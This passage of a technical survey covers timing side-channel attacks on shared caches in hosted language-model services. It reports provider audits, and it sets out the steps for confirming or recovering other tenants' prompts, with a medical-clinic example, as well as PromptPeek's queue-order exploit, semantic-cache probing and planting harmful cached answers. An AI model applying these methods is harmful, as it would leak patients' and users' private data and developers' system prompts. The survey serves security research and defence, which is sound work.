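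A test a year later suggests that Fireworks changed too. Between 12 November and 8 December 2025, Fahey tested Fireworks, OpenAI and Groq, using two separately registered accounts at each and the Stanford team's threshold of 10^-8. At Fireworks, the test detected cache hits on prompts from the same account (p = 3.8 × 10^-11) but not on prompts from the other account (p = 0.61). The same-account hits make the lack of cross-account hits more convincing, because they show that the test could detect hits at Fireworks. However, the Stanford team had tested a different model there, so Fireworks may have treated the two models differently all along.

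The timings are less helpful for the other two services, where they were misleading even within one account. At Groq, replies to the other account's text took 292 milliseconds on average, compared with 432 for new text, with a p-value of 0.0083. That is far from meeting the threshold, but it would be significant by ordinary standards. The cached-token counts are more reassuring, since neither service reported any hits across accounts.

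### What caching revealed about OpenAI's embedding model

The audit also showed that if OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, it must be decoder-only, which OpenAI had not published. The embedding model answered faster when only the opening of a prompt matched, and only decoder-only Transformers can reuse work when the ending changes. This result would reveal nothing new about a chat model, but embedding models may or may not be decoder-only.

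Gu and colleagues confirmed that changing the ending of the prompt also changed the embedding that came back. The service was therefore reusing earlier work to compute a new result, rather than returning a finished result from a cache that ignored the ending, which could have produced a similar speed-up.

One account is enough for this inference, because a user can produce the hit with their own earlier prompt. Separate caches for each tenant would not prevent it. The researchers saw only two full remedies, which were turning caching off or delaying hits so that they take as long as misses. They also noted that the leak reveals information about a model's design, not customer data, so a provider might reasonably leave it alone.

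### A survey that did not separate the accounts

Song and colleagues surveyed commercial services slightly earlier, with results dated 29 August 2024. They name Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI as popular services that share caches and are therefore open to timing attacks, but their method does not show that different customers shared a cache.

The researchers sent each service a request of 200 to 2,000 tokens that was likely to miss the cache, then repeated the identical request several times and compared the average delays. A faster repeat shows that the service reused earlier work, but they describe no second account, and the repeat would also be faster if every customer had a separate cache. The test found that seven of 11 services reused prompts: GPT-4o mini, Deep Infra, DeepSeek, Claude 3.5, Moonshot, Fireworks and SiliconFlow. It found no reuse by Qwen-max, Baidu's Ernie, Gemini or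 Groq.

The survey is a reasonable test for caching. Repeated requests were typically several hundred milliseconds faster than first requests. Their delay hardly depended on prompt length, while the delay of first requests grew almost in proportion to it, as one would expect if the service skipped prefill for repeats. Song and colleagues also set a high temperature, which makes the model choose its words more randomly. The replies differed between requests, so the service was not returning a stored answer.

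The evidence about Azure OpenAI comes from a separate list of platforms that offer semantic caching, which Song and colleagues compiled from the providers' documentation. An option for application developers to store replies does not show that unrelated customers receive one another's replies.

Seven services appear in both studies.

| Service | Song and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
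| Deep Infra | reuse | shared by all customers |
| Fireworks | reuse | shared by all customers |
| GPT-4o mini | reuse | shared within an organisation |
| Claude | reuse | shared within an organisation |
| DeepSeek | reuse | cache confirmed by token counts, invisible in timings, not shared between users |
| Gemini | no reuse detected | no caching detected |
| Groq | no reuse detected | no caching detected |

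The studies disagree only on whether DeepSeek's cache was visible in the timings. The service may have changed between August and the autumn. Song and colleagues also always sent the original request before the repeats, so anything that slows a first request would have looked like caching. The Stanford team avoided this by randomising the order.

For Claude and DeepSeek, the survey supports a narrower claim than Song and colleagues make. No leak was demonstrated between customers with separate accounts, but users of an application that sends everything through one account did share a cache. Song and colleagues show this in another experiment, in which a document-summarising application sent all its users' files to DeepSeek under a single key. They cite the Stanford audit for the claim that caches are also shared between organisations.

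### A do-it-yourself test

*KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (April 2026), a blog post with accompanying code, describes a tool that gives customers a simpler way to test a managed provider, but it reports no results from one. Its measurements come from the author's laptop and a rented GPU running vLLM with no separation between tenants.

About every ten seconds, the victim's program sends the same secret system prompt followed by a new question. The attacker's program first measures five typical cache hits and five typical misses, then tries five candidate texts, one of which is the secret.

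| Setup | Secret prompt | Typical miss | Typical hit | Right candidate | Four wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, llama.cpp, 1.1-billion-parameter model | 743 tokens | 195 ms | 11 ms | 45 ms | 268–276 ms |
| RTX 3090, vLLM, 3-billion-parameter model | 619 tokens | 120 ms | 69 ms | 76 ms | 133–136 ms |

In both cases, one request per candidate was enough to identify the secret. The author had padded the wrong candidates with neutral text to nearly the same length as the correct one. Without padding, a short miss can be faster than a long hit, so a wrong candidate can have the fastest response. One of the wrong candidates on the laptop had only 146 tokens before padding.

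The clean separation shows that an unprotected vLLM server leaks, at least when it is nearly idle. One such trial would be weak evidence about a provider, because the right candidate would come first one time in five by luck. A customer could repeat the test with a new secret each time. If the right candidate came first in all of 12 trials, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 4 in a billion, comparable to the Stanford threshold.

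In the vLLM run, the typical hit times came from the secret prompt itself. If the attacker's account sends the secret while calibrating, it may later hit its own cached copy, and a provider with a separate cache for every customer would appear to leak. More repetitions would not correct this error, so the tester should calibrate on a different text of the same length.

The post warns that a repeated guess can hit the attacker's own entry, and suggests waiting for eviction or switching to a new API key. A new key would not help on the services that leak, because when all customers share the cache, a request made with the new key can still hit the old key's entry.

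### Later audits

The 2024 figures remain the standard ones. *From Models to Services*, a November 2026 survey of the security of hosted models, still cites the Stanford audit for how many providers share their caches. The broadest later measurement, *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), covers relays rather than providers. Relays are companies that pass their customers' requests on to model providers, often under the relay's own account.

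The cached-token counts in the replies allowed a much shorter test. Customer A sends a long random prompt, customer B sends the same prompt, A repeats it, and B sends an unrelated one. If A and B share a cache, the four counts are 0, h, h, 0, where h is the number of tokens reused. If they don't, the counts are 0, 0, h, 0. The hit on A's repeat shows that the service was caching at the time, and the miss on B's unrelated prompt shows that it does not report hits for everything. If A's own repeat misses, the result is inconclusive, though someone running a simpler test might have mistaken it for good isolation.

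Sun and colleagues selected the 28 eligible closed chat models that appeared in the daily top-50 usage rankings of OpenRouter, a large relay, during one week in the summer of 2026. Two accounts could read each other's cache entries for 12 of these models. One model gave a negative result on the route tested, 11 were inconclusive, and four went untested. All the tests used the same pair of accounts, so another pair might have given different results. The tests also provide little evidence about how model providers treat their direct customers, since a provider may see all of OpenRouter's traffic as coming from one customer.

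Sun and colleagues also tested three providers directly, without naming them. Two kept the accounts or workspaces apart. At the third, two teams that used the same new identifier for conversation and routing showed 832 more cached tokens than a background level of 128. The researchers call this an association because they did not vary the identifier to test whether it was the cause. It is also unclear from the counts whether an outsider could have detected the sharing from timings alone.

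## Confirming a guess about another tenant's prompt

When two customers share a cache, the attack that takes the fewest requests is confirming a guess about the other customer's prompt. The attacker already has the text and only needs to learn whether it is in the cache, which one request can reveal in principle. Recovering unknown text takes far more requests because almost every guess is wrong.

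### What each goal costs

Addagada sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to find out and what they already know. In the table, V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and L is the number of unknown tokens.

| Goal | What the attacker already knows | Guesses needed | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | nothing about the unknown text | V^L | recover a doctor's free-text note |
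| Identification | a set of C candidates | up to C | find out which of 20 known preambles the clinic uses |
| Filling a field | the template around the field | number of possible values | find the condition on a patient's line |
| Confirmation | one specific value | 1 | check whether the clinic asked about Maria Lopez and asthma |
| Enumeration | a list of values | length of the list | check every employee of a company |

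With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a block of 16 unknown tokens has 152,000^16 possible contents, or about 10^83. If the only unknown in the block is an eight-digit account number, there are 10^8 possibilities, or 10^4 to 10^6 if the attacker knows the digits that identify the branch or issuer. Checking whether the block names a particular patient with a particular condition takes a single guess.

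At 5,000 requests per minute, trying every eight-digit number would take two weeks, by which time the entry would probably be gone, but trying 10,000 numbers would take two minutes. Large blocks therefore protect free text much better than forms. vLLM 0.26 rejects blocks of a single token, which makes guessing free text hopeless, but Addagada warns that this doesn't protect a prompt whose template the attacker knows.

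Free-text chat is comparatively safe, since two people rarely type the same words. Prompts that are identical except for one sensitive field are the least safe. Addagada also worries about coding assistants, which put long stretches of a company's source code at the start of each prompt, because this shared text is both confidential and easy to detect.

The published success rates are for different goals, so they can't be ranked. An attack that picks the right text from ten candidates 90% of the time may be much weaker than one that correctly fills in a free-form field 50% of the time.

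### Whether one request is enough

The single guess in the table applies only if the attacker knows every other token in the block. Suppose the clinic's preamble ends at a block boundary and the next block begins "Patient: Maria Lopez. Condition: asthma." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, this line takes up nine of the block's 16 tokens, and the start of the staff's question fills the other seven. To confirm the name, the attacker also has to get the condition and the start of the question right in the same request.

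With 500 possible names and 500 possible conditions, an attacker who knows the question would still have 250,000 combinations to try. If a block boundary fell between the name and the condition, the attacker could guess the name first and then the condition, which would take at most 1,000 guesses. If the prompt ended after "asthma.", its last block would be incomplete. vLLM stores only full blocks, so the attacker would also have to guess the first words of the model's reply, which would fill the block.

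Noise is the other difficulty. Sun and Xiao tested single-block cache hits on an idle vLLM server with an L40S processor and an 8-billion-parameter model, where one block saves about a millisecond. The probe's own delay was almost useless for detecting a hit. An attacker relying on it would be only 7 percentage points more likely to answer "cached" when the block was in the cache than when it was not. With a second model of the same size, the difference was 16 points.

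Sun and Xiao got a far better reading with four requests, by using the fact that the engine works in steps of at most 2,048 tokens:

1. A long request of new text fills two whole steps.
2. The guess follows, with some filler after it.
3. A third request is just long enough to fill the rest of the next step, provided the guess hits.
4. A fourth request keeps the engine busy for one more step.

If the guess is wrong, the engine has to compute 16 more tokens. The last 16 tokens of the third request then no longer fit and have to wait for another step, so its reply arrives about 150 milliseconds later. This increases the timing difference from one millisecond to a full step. The gap between the chances of answering "cached" after a correct guess and after a wrong one rose from 7 percentage points to more than 98.

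This version requires an otherwise idle server. When other customers' requests are in the queue, the attacker needs the more elaborate bursts of 20 to 176 requests. On the L40S, Sun and Xiao's proof that the reading is correct could cover only texts of about 34 tokens or more, and the shortest text they tried under load had 256. This method therefore cannot confirm a guess about a patient's line on a busy server.

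The attacker also cannot simply repeat an ordinary probe and average the results, because each repetition may hit the cached copy that the first one left. When Yan and Zhang repeated a guess, they could tell hits from misses no better than chance.

Even an accurate reading can mislead if most guesses are wrong. In Sun and Xiao's trials on texts of 256 tokens or more, with the server at up to half its capacity, the most cautious version of the attack answered "cached" in 732 of 733 trials in which the text was in the cache, and in one of 782 in which it was not. With so few errors, the true rate of false alarms, f, is uncertain, but it is below 0.61% with 95% confidence. If a share p of the attacker's guesses are right, and the attack recognises practically all of those, then

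share of "cached" answers that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

At the upper limit for f, this gives 62% when one guess in 100 is right and 14% when one in 1,000 is. Someone who checks a long list of people, few of whom are patients, may get more false alarms than real hits. False alarms are much less of a problem for someone who saw Maria Lopez enter the clinic this morning.

Confirming a guess with a single request works best on long texts. Song and colleagues showed this over the internet with the application that summarised its users' documents through one DeepSeek account. The attacker had 200 documents of interest, each roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, and the victim uploaded 100 of them. The attacker sent each document once and counted any reply that began within two seconds as a hit. Accuracy averaged 89%, with 5% false positives. The attacker gained no new text but learned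 which documents somebody else was reading. Song and colleagues point out that this could reveal that a law firm is working on a particular merger, or that an investor is studying a particular company.

Sun and Xiao tested whether an attacker could identify a passage in another user's prompt. The application searched a collection of 48 Wikipedia articles, cut into 429 passages, and put the passages it found into the prompt. The attacker knew when the other user asked and had to say which of four passages the application had placed first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% for random guessing. In between 1.9% and 2.8% of probes, the attacker would have mistaken one of the wrong passages for a cached one, partly because earlier probes had put it in the cache.

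### Filling in a medical form

In *InputSnatch*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024) attacked a system much like the clinic's, modelled on a Chinese online medical service. Users fill in six fields: age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration and the kind of advice they want. The application inserts the answers into a fixed template, always in the same order, and pads the disease and symptom fields to 100 characters with placeholder text. The padding helps the attacker because each padded field then covers at least one block and the next field starts at a predictable place.

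The first of the attack's two parts converts reply times into counts of matching blocks. For a prompt of n tokens, of which k are in the cache, Zheng and colleagues treat prefill time as proportional to n(n − k), so at a fixed prompt length each additional matching block saves the same amount of time. They trained a statistical model on 600 timed requests, and it gave the exact number of matching blocks in 86% to 87% of tests and correctly identified which fields matched in at least 97%. The block counts are less accurate because neighbouring counts produce overlapping times, but an error of one block rarely changes the result for a whole field.

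The second part is choosing the guesses. The attacker tries every age and gender, since there are few. Once a guess hits the cache, the attacker keeps it and moves on to the next field, filling the later fields with random text. Each confirmed field also narrows the guesses for the next, because some diseases are more common at certain ages and some symptoms go with certain diseases. Zheng and colleagues learned these patterns from 16,276 forms they extracted from real conversations between patients and doctors. Without such shortcuts, the attacker would face more than 2 × 10^42 possible forms.

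They tested the attack on 400 forms, half from the same data and half written by ChatGPT, using a 70-billion-parameter model on their own vLLM server. They tried four ways of choosing guesses, first without limits and then with limits of five minutes per form, 5,000 requests per minute, and 250,000 tokens of cache.

| How the attacker chose guesses | Disease, with limits | Symptoms, with limits | Whole form, with limits | Whole form, no limits | Average attempts, no limits |
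|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values from the training data | 45.5% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 22.0% | 6,868 |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 54.0% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 26.5% | 2,904 |
| Word by word, by probability | 62.0% | 12.5% | 9.5% | 49.0% | 502,720 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 659,920 |

The paper's summary gives success rates of 62% for diseases and 13.5% for symptom descriptions, but these come from different methods, and no single attacker achieved both. The best success rate for the whole form was one in eight.

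Much of the success in guessing diseases comes from how predictable they are. Guessing random values from the training data already found 45.5% of them, so the best method added only 16.5 percentage points. Symptoms are harder to guess because people describe them in many more ways, and an attack on a prefix cache has to reproduce the exact wording.

Time was the tightest of the three limits. The two best methods averaged about 240 and 390 attempts per minute, far below the permitted 5,000, and used less than a quarter of the cache. An attacker who sent more requests in parallel might do better, although the extra load would make the timings noisier. The five-minute limit seems to have been loosely enforced, because the average listed for the word-by-word method is 348 seconds.

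Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their attack can't link a form to a person, since none of the six fields is a name. The attack reveals only that somebody of a certain age and gender has a certain disease. Song and colleagues criticise it for needing a known template and for not clearing the attacker's own requests from the cache. The need for a known template matters less for an application like the clinic's, where the template is the same for every customer.

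Yan and Zhang later repeated the attack on prompts that contained a patient's name and a medical condition after a shared preamble. The attacker had dictionaries of 500 names and 500 conditions. The attack recovered both in 59.4% of 500 prompts with a 14-billion-parameter model, 34.2% with an 8-billion-parameter model and none with a 1.8-billion-parameter model, whose hits and misses were too similar in timing. A random guess at both would be right once in 250,000 tries. The conditions favoured the attacker. The server handled one request at a time, and it matched prompts token by token, so the attacker could guess the name and the condition separately. This is the closest published test to the clinic example, and it suggests that a large model on a quiet server could leak a patient's name and condition to someone with a good list of both.

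### Guessing the topic in a semantic cache

All these attacks require the victim's exact words. A semantic cache removes that requirement because it matches questions by meaning. The vendor of the clinic's assistant might put one in front of the model to avoid paying twice for the same question.

*Similarity Is Not Validity*, a 2026 paper on attacks against such caches, describes the usual design. Each entry holds an earlier question k, the list of numbers E(k) that an embedding model computes from it, and the answer. For a new question q, the cache computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

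cos(E(k), E(q)) = E(k) · E(q) / (|E(k)| |E(q)|)

The cosine similarity of two question embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction. If the similarity between a new question and a stored one reaches a set threshold, the cache returns the stored answer. Otherwise the model answers the question, and the cache stores the question and the new answer. Song and colleagues give 0.8 as the default threshold in GPTCache, a widely used open-source semantic cache. Their example of a match is "give me suggestions for a comedy movie" and "recommend a comedy movie".

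A hit skips the model, so the time gap between a hit and a miss is much larger than in a prefix cache. Song and colleagues report milliseconds for a hit and up to several seconds for a miss. In Yan and Zhang's tests on their own server, the average gap ranged from about 70 milliseconds with the smallest model to 450 milliseconds with the largest. With a gap that large, one measurement is usually enough to tell a hit from a miss. Yan and Zhang could tell whether somebody had asked about a given medical topic in 99.2% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They picked the right topic from ten candidates at least 96% of the time, and from 40 candidates between 54% and 62% of the time.

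When an attacker's prompt hits a semantic cache, the attacker gets not only a timing signal but also the answer the model wrote for the other customer, which may repeat details from that customer's question.

Zheng and colleagues searched a semantic cache, GPTCache with a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, for a victim's legal questions. GPT-4 had written the victim's questions, about 30 in each of 13 areas of law. To guess them, the researchers took 200,000 real questions in those areas from a Chinese legal advice service and grouped them by meaning. They then sent a typical question from each group, skipping any that was too similar to one already sent.

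The attacker's hit rate on the victim's question ranged from 43% for infringement to 100% for traffic accidents, property disputes and resettlement. Company law was at 70%, and the unweighted average across areas was 85%. Each area had 30 questions, so 43% is only 13 hits and the differences between areas are rough. An attacker can therefore find out roughly what somebody asked without knowing any of the wording, at least when they have a large collection of similar questions to learn from.

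Song and colleagues tested a more specific guess, that a particular person is linked to a particular condition. The victim asked a chatbot, in varying words, to draft an agenda for a team meeting about the treatment of a named patient with a named condition. The attacker sent up to five versions of this request, chosen to be typical phrasings but not too similar to one another, and counted any cache hit as a yes. Between rounds, the attacker sent 1,000 unrelated requests to clear the cache. The table shows how often the attacker got a yes, depending on what the victim had actually asked, with 500 tests per row.

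| What the victim asked about | One version sent | Five versions sent |
|---|---|---|
| The right name and condition | 81.4% | 95.4% |
| The right name, another condition | 11.6% | 15.2% |
| Another name, the right condition | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| Something unrelated | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The false positive rate averaged only 4.5% with one version and 5.6% with five, but half the false samples were unrelated questions, which are easy to rule out. The second row gives the relevant rates for an attacker who already knows that Maria Lopez is a patient and wants to know her condition. Suppose the clinic has asked about one of ten equally likely conditions. With one version, a positive result for asthma is then correct 0.814 × 0.1 / (0.814 × 0.1 + 0.116 × 0.9) = 44% of the time. With five versions, the figure is 41%, because the extra versions add false hits as well as real ones. Both figures are well above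 the 10% the attacker started with, but far from proof.

### Why a salt does not protect a semantic cache

In a prefix cache, a per-tenant salt gives two tenants unrelated keys for identical text, because changing any part of a good hash function's input scrambles its entire output. Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect.

An embedding model, by contrast, must give similar texts similar embeddings, or paraphrases would never match. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, describe embeddings as fuzzy hashes and argue that the property that makes them useful is incompatible with the avalanche effect. If an operator added each tenant's salt to its questions before computing the embeddings, the two customers' questions might still be similar enough to match. A longer salt might push them further apart, but it would also make one tenant's unrelated questions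 look more alike, and the cache would start returning wrong answers. Hashing the embedding together with a salt would separate the tenants completely, but paraphrases would no longer match because their embeddings differ slightly.

Addagada concludes that salts can't isolate a semantic cache and that operators have to divide its search index by tenant, although the study does not test this. The cache then compares each question only with earlier questions from the same tenant. Operators can keep a separate index for each tenant, or label each entry with its tenant and search only that tenant's entries.

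The cache has to restrict entries by tenant before it searches them. If it finds the closest entry among all tenants and only then checks who owns it, the clinic's entry may be closer than the second customer's own. The cache then rejects the clinic's entry and reports a miss. The second customer expected a hit, so the miss reveals that somebody else asked a similar question.

A salt can still help in some research systems that reuse keys and values for prompts of similar meaning. These systems find such prompts by sorting embeddings into numbered groups. Two prompts match if their group numbers are equal, so an operator could combine the group number with the tenant's salt.

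Some recent systems already divide their semantic caches. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a search assistant that keeps a separate semantic cache for each session to protect privacy, and deletes entries after five minutes. It deliberately shares its stored embeddings of web pages among all sessions, so timing might still reveal which pages other users' searches had fetched. *Local-Splitter* (2026), a tool that reduces the cost of coding assistants, separates entries by workspace, mainly to avoid returning answers that are outdated or about another project.

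The model provider can't keep an application's customers separate in a cache that the application runs itself. If the vendor of the clinic's assistant runs its own semantic cache, a request that hits that cache never reaches the provider, so separate prefix caches at the provider make no difference. The vendor has to divide the semantic cache's index by clinic.

### Planting answers in a shared semantic cache

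Most recent work on semantic caches concerns a different attack, in which the attacker changes what other customers receive. The attacker looks for a request that makes the model write a harmful answer but has an embedding close to that of an ordinary question. The cache stores the answer, and the next customer who asks the ordinary question gets it. Zhang and colleagues automated the search for such requests without access to the target's embedding model, by developing them on a publicly available one. The victim's question hit the planted entry in 86% of cases, and in 90.6% when they attacked an agent that reuses stored tool calls.

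Raising the threshold does not solve this, because valid and invalid matches overlap in similarity, as *Similarity Is Not Validity* reports. *LaCache* (2026) presents a defence that reduced the hit rate of one such attack to zero with almost no extra delay. Defences of this kind try to reject matches between questions that differ in meaning. They would not stop someone from confirming a guess about the clinic, because a correct guess means the same as the clinic's question, so the stored answer would still come back quickly. Dividing the index by tenant stops both attacks between customers, because the cache never compares one customer's question with another's entry.

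## Recovering an unknown prompt one token at a time

An attacker without a list of likely texts can still try to recover a prompt from left to right. A prefix cache matches text from the first token onwards, so the attacker can guess one token at a time, keeping each guess that lengthens the match. Researchers have recovered entire prompts this way on their own servers, but Gu and colleagues failed when they tried it on commercial services.

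### The guessing loop

In each round, a language model on the attacker's own computer uses the text recovered so far to rank possible next tokens. The attacker sends the server that text with one of these tokens added. If the server's behaviour reveals a longer match, the attacker keeps the token and starts the next round. If not, they try another token.

When the attacker can check each token separately, the costs add up instead of multiplying. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, finding 16 unknown tokens takes at most 16 × 152,000 guesses, or 2.4 million, instead of about 10^83. The local model reduces this much further. If it ranks the correct tokens in places r_1, r_2, …, r_L, and the attacker tries its suggestions in order, then

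total guesses = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_L

Most words in ordinary prose are near the top of such a ranking, but a surname or an odd symbol may be thousands of places down. The tokens that take the most guesses are often the ones the attacker most wants to know.

The loop works only if the cache reveals when a match is one token longer. SGLang's cache does this with single-token pages, and all the attacks in this section target SGLang. The local model also needs the server's tokenizer, or it would split the text at different points.

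If the attacker accepts a wrong token, every later guess misses the cache, because nothing after that token can match the victim's prompt.

### Reading a match from the response time

Song and colleagues, who first posted their attack in September 2024, aimed it at a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application puts before every user's message. Developers often treat these instructions as trade secrets. The attacker is an ordinary user of the chatbot and can also send prompts directly to the model server behind it. Testing one guess takes four steps:

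1. The attacker sends unrelated requests until the old entries have left the cache.
2. The attacker sends the chatbot a message. The application puts its system prompt in front, so the server stores the keys and values of that prompt.
3. The attacker times the recovered text plus the guessed token against a known miss, the same text with a rare token at the end. If the guess was faster by more than a set threshold, the reading counts as a hit.
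4. The attacker repeats this until there are ten readings, and accepts the token if more than five are hits.

The second step solves the problem of repeated guesses hitting the attacker's own cached copy. The attacker can empty the cache as often as necessary because querying the chatbot caches its system prompt again. This works for system prompts but not for private messages. A stranger with access to the clinic's assistant could make it resend its system prompt, but only the clinic's staff will send the line about Maria Lopez.

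Voting among ten readings lowers the false-hit rate from 10% to the 0.3% mentioned earlier. If the readings were independent, the rate would fall to about 0.015%. The measured rate is 20 times higher, which suggests that some disturbances affect several readings in a row.

The low rate of false hits matters because the attacker usually has to reject several wrong tokens before reaching the right one. With 20 wrong tokens to reject, an attacker who relied on single readings would accept one of them 88% of the time. With the vote, this falls to 6%.

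### The cost and yield of the timing attack

For their main experiment, Song and colleagues took 200 prompts from a public collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts. They used the rest to train the guesser, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for a few hours on one A100. The chatbot used a 70-billion-parameter model and ran on their local network.

They report an average of 5.57 guesses and 111.46 queries for each recovered token. The two averages agree because each guess takes 20 queries, ten to time the guessed token and ten to time the known miss. Their longest recovery took 513 guesses and 10,260 queries, also 20 per guess. These figures come from the fourth version of the paper and differ from those in earlier versions.

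The 111 queries do not include the requests that clear the cache. If every pair of timings needs a freshly cleared cache, recovering one token requires about 56 clearings. Each clearing takes 15 requests and five seconds, so clearing adds more than 800 requests and nearly five minutes per token. The longest recovery would have taken about seven hours.

The average also leaves out tokens that the attacker failed to find. In a separate simulation, Song and colleagues included the queries spent on those tokens, which raised the number of queries per recovered token from 119 to 215. Money is a smaller obstacle, since at March 2025 prices the queries for one recovered token would have cost a tenth of a cent with DeepSeek's chat model and 16 cents with OpenAI's o1.

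The attack recovered tokens with a success rate of 89%. If each token had an independent 89% chance, the chance of recovering 20 in a row would be

0.89^20 ≈ 0.10

At a constant 89% success rate per token, the average run before the first failure would be about eight tokens. The reported lengths are roughly in line with this rate. The best 100 of the 200 prompts averaged 11.58 tokens, compared with a predicted 14 or so, and the best 50 averaged 17.9, compared with about 20. The longest recovery, 81 tokens, is well above what 200 attempts would normally produce at that rate, so some prompts must be much easier to guess than others.

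That longest recovery was the opening of a travel planner's prompt, with instructions to act as a "dedicated travel itinerary assistant" and prepare well-organised plans based on the user's preferences. Much of this is predictable, and a guesser trained on thousands of similar prompts would often propose it unaided. A confidential rule or an unusual product name would be more valuable and much harder to recover.

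Song and colleagues made at most 80 guesses at each position. They say the main limit on how much text they recovered was the guesser rather than the timing measurements, and they expect to recover more with a larger model, more training and a higher cap on guesses. A higher cap would also produce more false hits. If each wrong guess has a 0.3% chance of being accepted, an attacker who tests 80 wrong tokens already has a 21% chance of accepting at least one.

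### Reading a match from the order of replies

Wu and colleagues presented a different attack, PromptPeek, at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. It exploits the way SGLang decides which request to run next. When more requests arrive than the server can run at once, the rest wait in a queue. Under SGLang's default policy at the time, longest prefix match, the server first runs the waiting request whose opening tokens have the longest match in the cache, even if that match is longer by only one token. The policy saves work because the server uses cached entries before it has to evict them.

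A correct guess therefore moves ahead of the wrong ones in the queue. But requests can also arrive in a different order by chance, so the attacker surrounds the guesses with filler requests to make the change unmistakable. Each filler consists of the recovered text plus the same very unlikely token, such as a percent sign. Suppose the attacker has recovered the clinic's prompt up to "Patient: Maria" and wants to test three surnames. With only three fillers on each side, the order would be:

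| Situation | Order |
|---|---|
| As sent | filler, filler, filler, Keller, Lopez, Rossi, filler, filler, filler |
| Replies if "Lopez" is right | filler, filler, filler, **Lopez**, filler, filler, filler, Keller, Rossi |
| Replies if no surname is right | filler, filler, filler, filler, filler, filler, Keller, Lopez, Rossi |

The first fillers occupy the server, so everything sent after them waits. While they run, the server caches their text, including the percent sign. All later fillers then match one token beyond "Maria", and so does the right surname, because the clinic's own prompt is in the cache. The scheduler keeps these requests in order and moves the wrong surnames to the end, because they match only as far as "Maria". On a real server, each group of fillers has to be larger than the number of requests the server can run at once.

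In PromptPeek, the attacker checks which reply arrives first but never measures how long any reply takes, although other papers often describe it as a latency attack. Abu Bakar, for example, calls it a "token-by-token timing loop". Noise that would hide a gap of a fraction of a millisecond may leave the order of the replies unchanged. However, PromptPeek stops working if the server handles requests in order of arrival, whereas the attack by Song and colleagues does not depend on the scheduling policy.

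Reading the order also means that the attacker needs to send each guess only once, so the copy it leaves in the cache doesn't distort a later reading. The copies still take up memory and may eventually push out the victim's prompt. The attacker checks for this by resending an old wrong guess among new fillers. If it drops to the end of the queue, the server has evicted it. The victim's prompt is older and has probably been evicted too, so the attacker moves on to another one.

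To start on a new prompt, the attacker fills the server's memory with long, unrelated requests so that it evicts nearly everything, then waits for other users to send prompts. The attacker can't normally choose whose prompt this will be, but Wu and colleagues note exceptions when a colleague of the attacker uses a recognisable template or the service's own template includes a name or account number.

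### What PromptPeek recovered

Wu and colleagues tested PromptPeek in three scenarios on their own SGLang server, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an A100. In the first, the attacker knew nothing about the prompt. In the second, the attacker knew the template and wanted the user's input. In the third, the attacker knew the input and the model's reply and wanted the template. The table shows how many prompts the attack recovered in full and how many guesses it needed per token.

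| Type of prompt | Tested | Whole prompt: full recoveries | Guesses per token | Input: full recoveries | Guesses per token | Template: full recoveries | Guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blanks | 180 | 56 | 212 | 170 | 132 | 102 | 59 |
| Role-playing | 153 | 120 | 126 | 151 | 68 | 150 | 21 |
| Single instruction | 1,000 | 899 | 172 | 997 | 50 | 995 | 18 |

The paper's headline success rates, averaged over the three prompt types, are 95% for whole prompts, 99% for inputs and 98% for templates. These rates count partial recoveries as successes. The attacker with no prior knowledge recovered at least part of 87% of fill-in-the-blank prompts, but the full text of only 31%. These prompts came from an online marketplace, and their emojis, typos and irregular layouts made them harder to predict.

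More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few took thousands. In a question about the division of the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. In a prompt asking the model to translate a Turkish sentence beginning with "istanbulu", the attack failed to find the first token, "ist", in 1,200 guesses. Prompts with rare tokens near the beginning are therefore much harder to recover, and Wu and colleagues suggest using this as a possible defence.

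Knowing the template makes the attack much more dangerous, because the attacker only has to guess the private details. One template asked for an exercise and meal plan based on the user's gender, age, weight and height. The attacker recovered all four ("male", "35", "90kg" and "5 feet 9 inches") with 60 guesses. From a longer template for budget advice, the attacker recovered only part of the input, including a monthly income of $4,000 and a list of regular expenses.

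These counts all leave out the filler requests. The test server ran at most 16 requests at once, so each batch needs at least 17 fillers before the guesses and 17 after them. The tests behind these counts used one guess per batch, so including fillers would bring the total to 35 requests per guess, or about 6,000 per token for whole single-instruction prompts. An attacker can reduce this overhead by testing many guesses together. A batch of 50 guesses has less than one filler per guess, although some of the guesses will be unnecessary.

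The cost tests also had only one other user on the server. In a separate test with conversational prompts, Wu and colleagues varied the number of users, each of whom sent 40 requests every three hours. With up to 200 users, the attacker recovered nearly the whole prompt each time. With more users, the recovered length fell substantially because their requests filled the memory and the server evicted the target sooner. Two hundred such users together send about 0.7 requests per second, a light load for a commercial service.

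This decline happens because the server evicts the target prompt from its cache before PromptPeek can finish recovering it, so more memory helps the attacker. The decline Abu Bakar measured on a busy server had a different cause, since load made hits and misses harder to tell apart. In another test of PromptPeek with 200 users, recovery got worse when the graphics processor had less than 70 gigabytes of memory. Moving old cache entries to ordinary memory or disk would keep them for longer and give the attacker more time.

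Newer models make the attack easier in the same way because they store less data for each token. Wu and colleagues repeated the role-playing test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, whose attention heads share keys and values. This time the attack recovered all 153 prompts in full in every scenario, although recovering whole prompts took 306 guesses per token instead of 126.

### Training a better guesser

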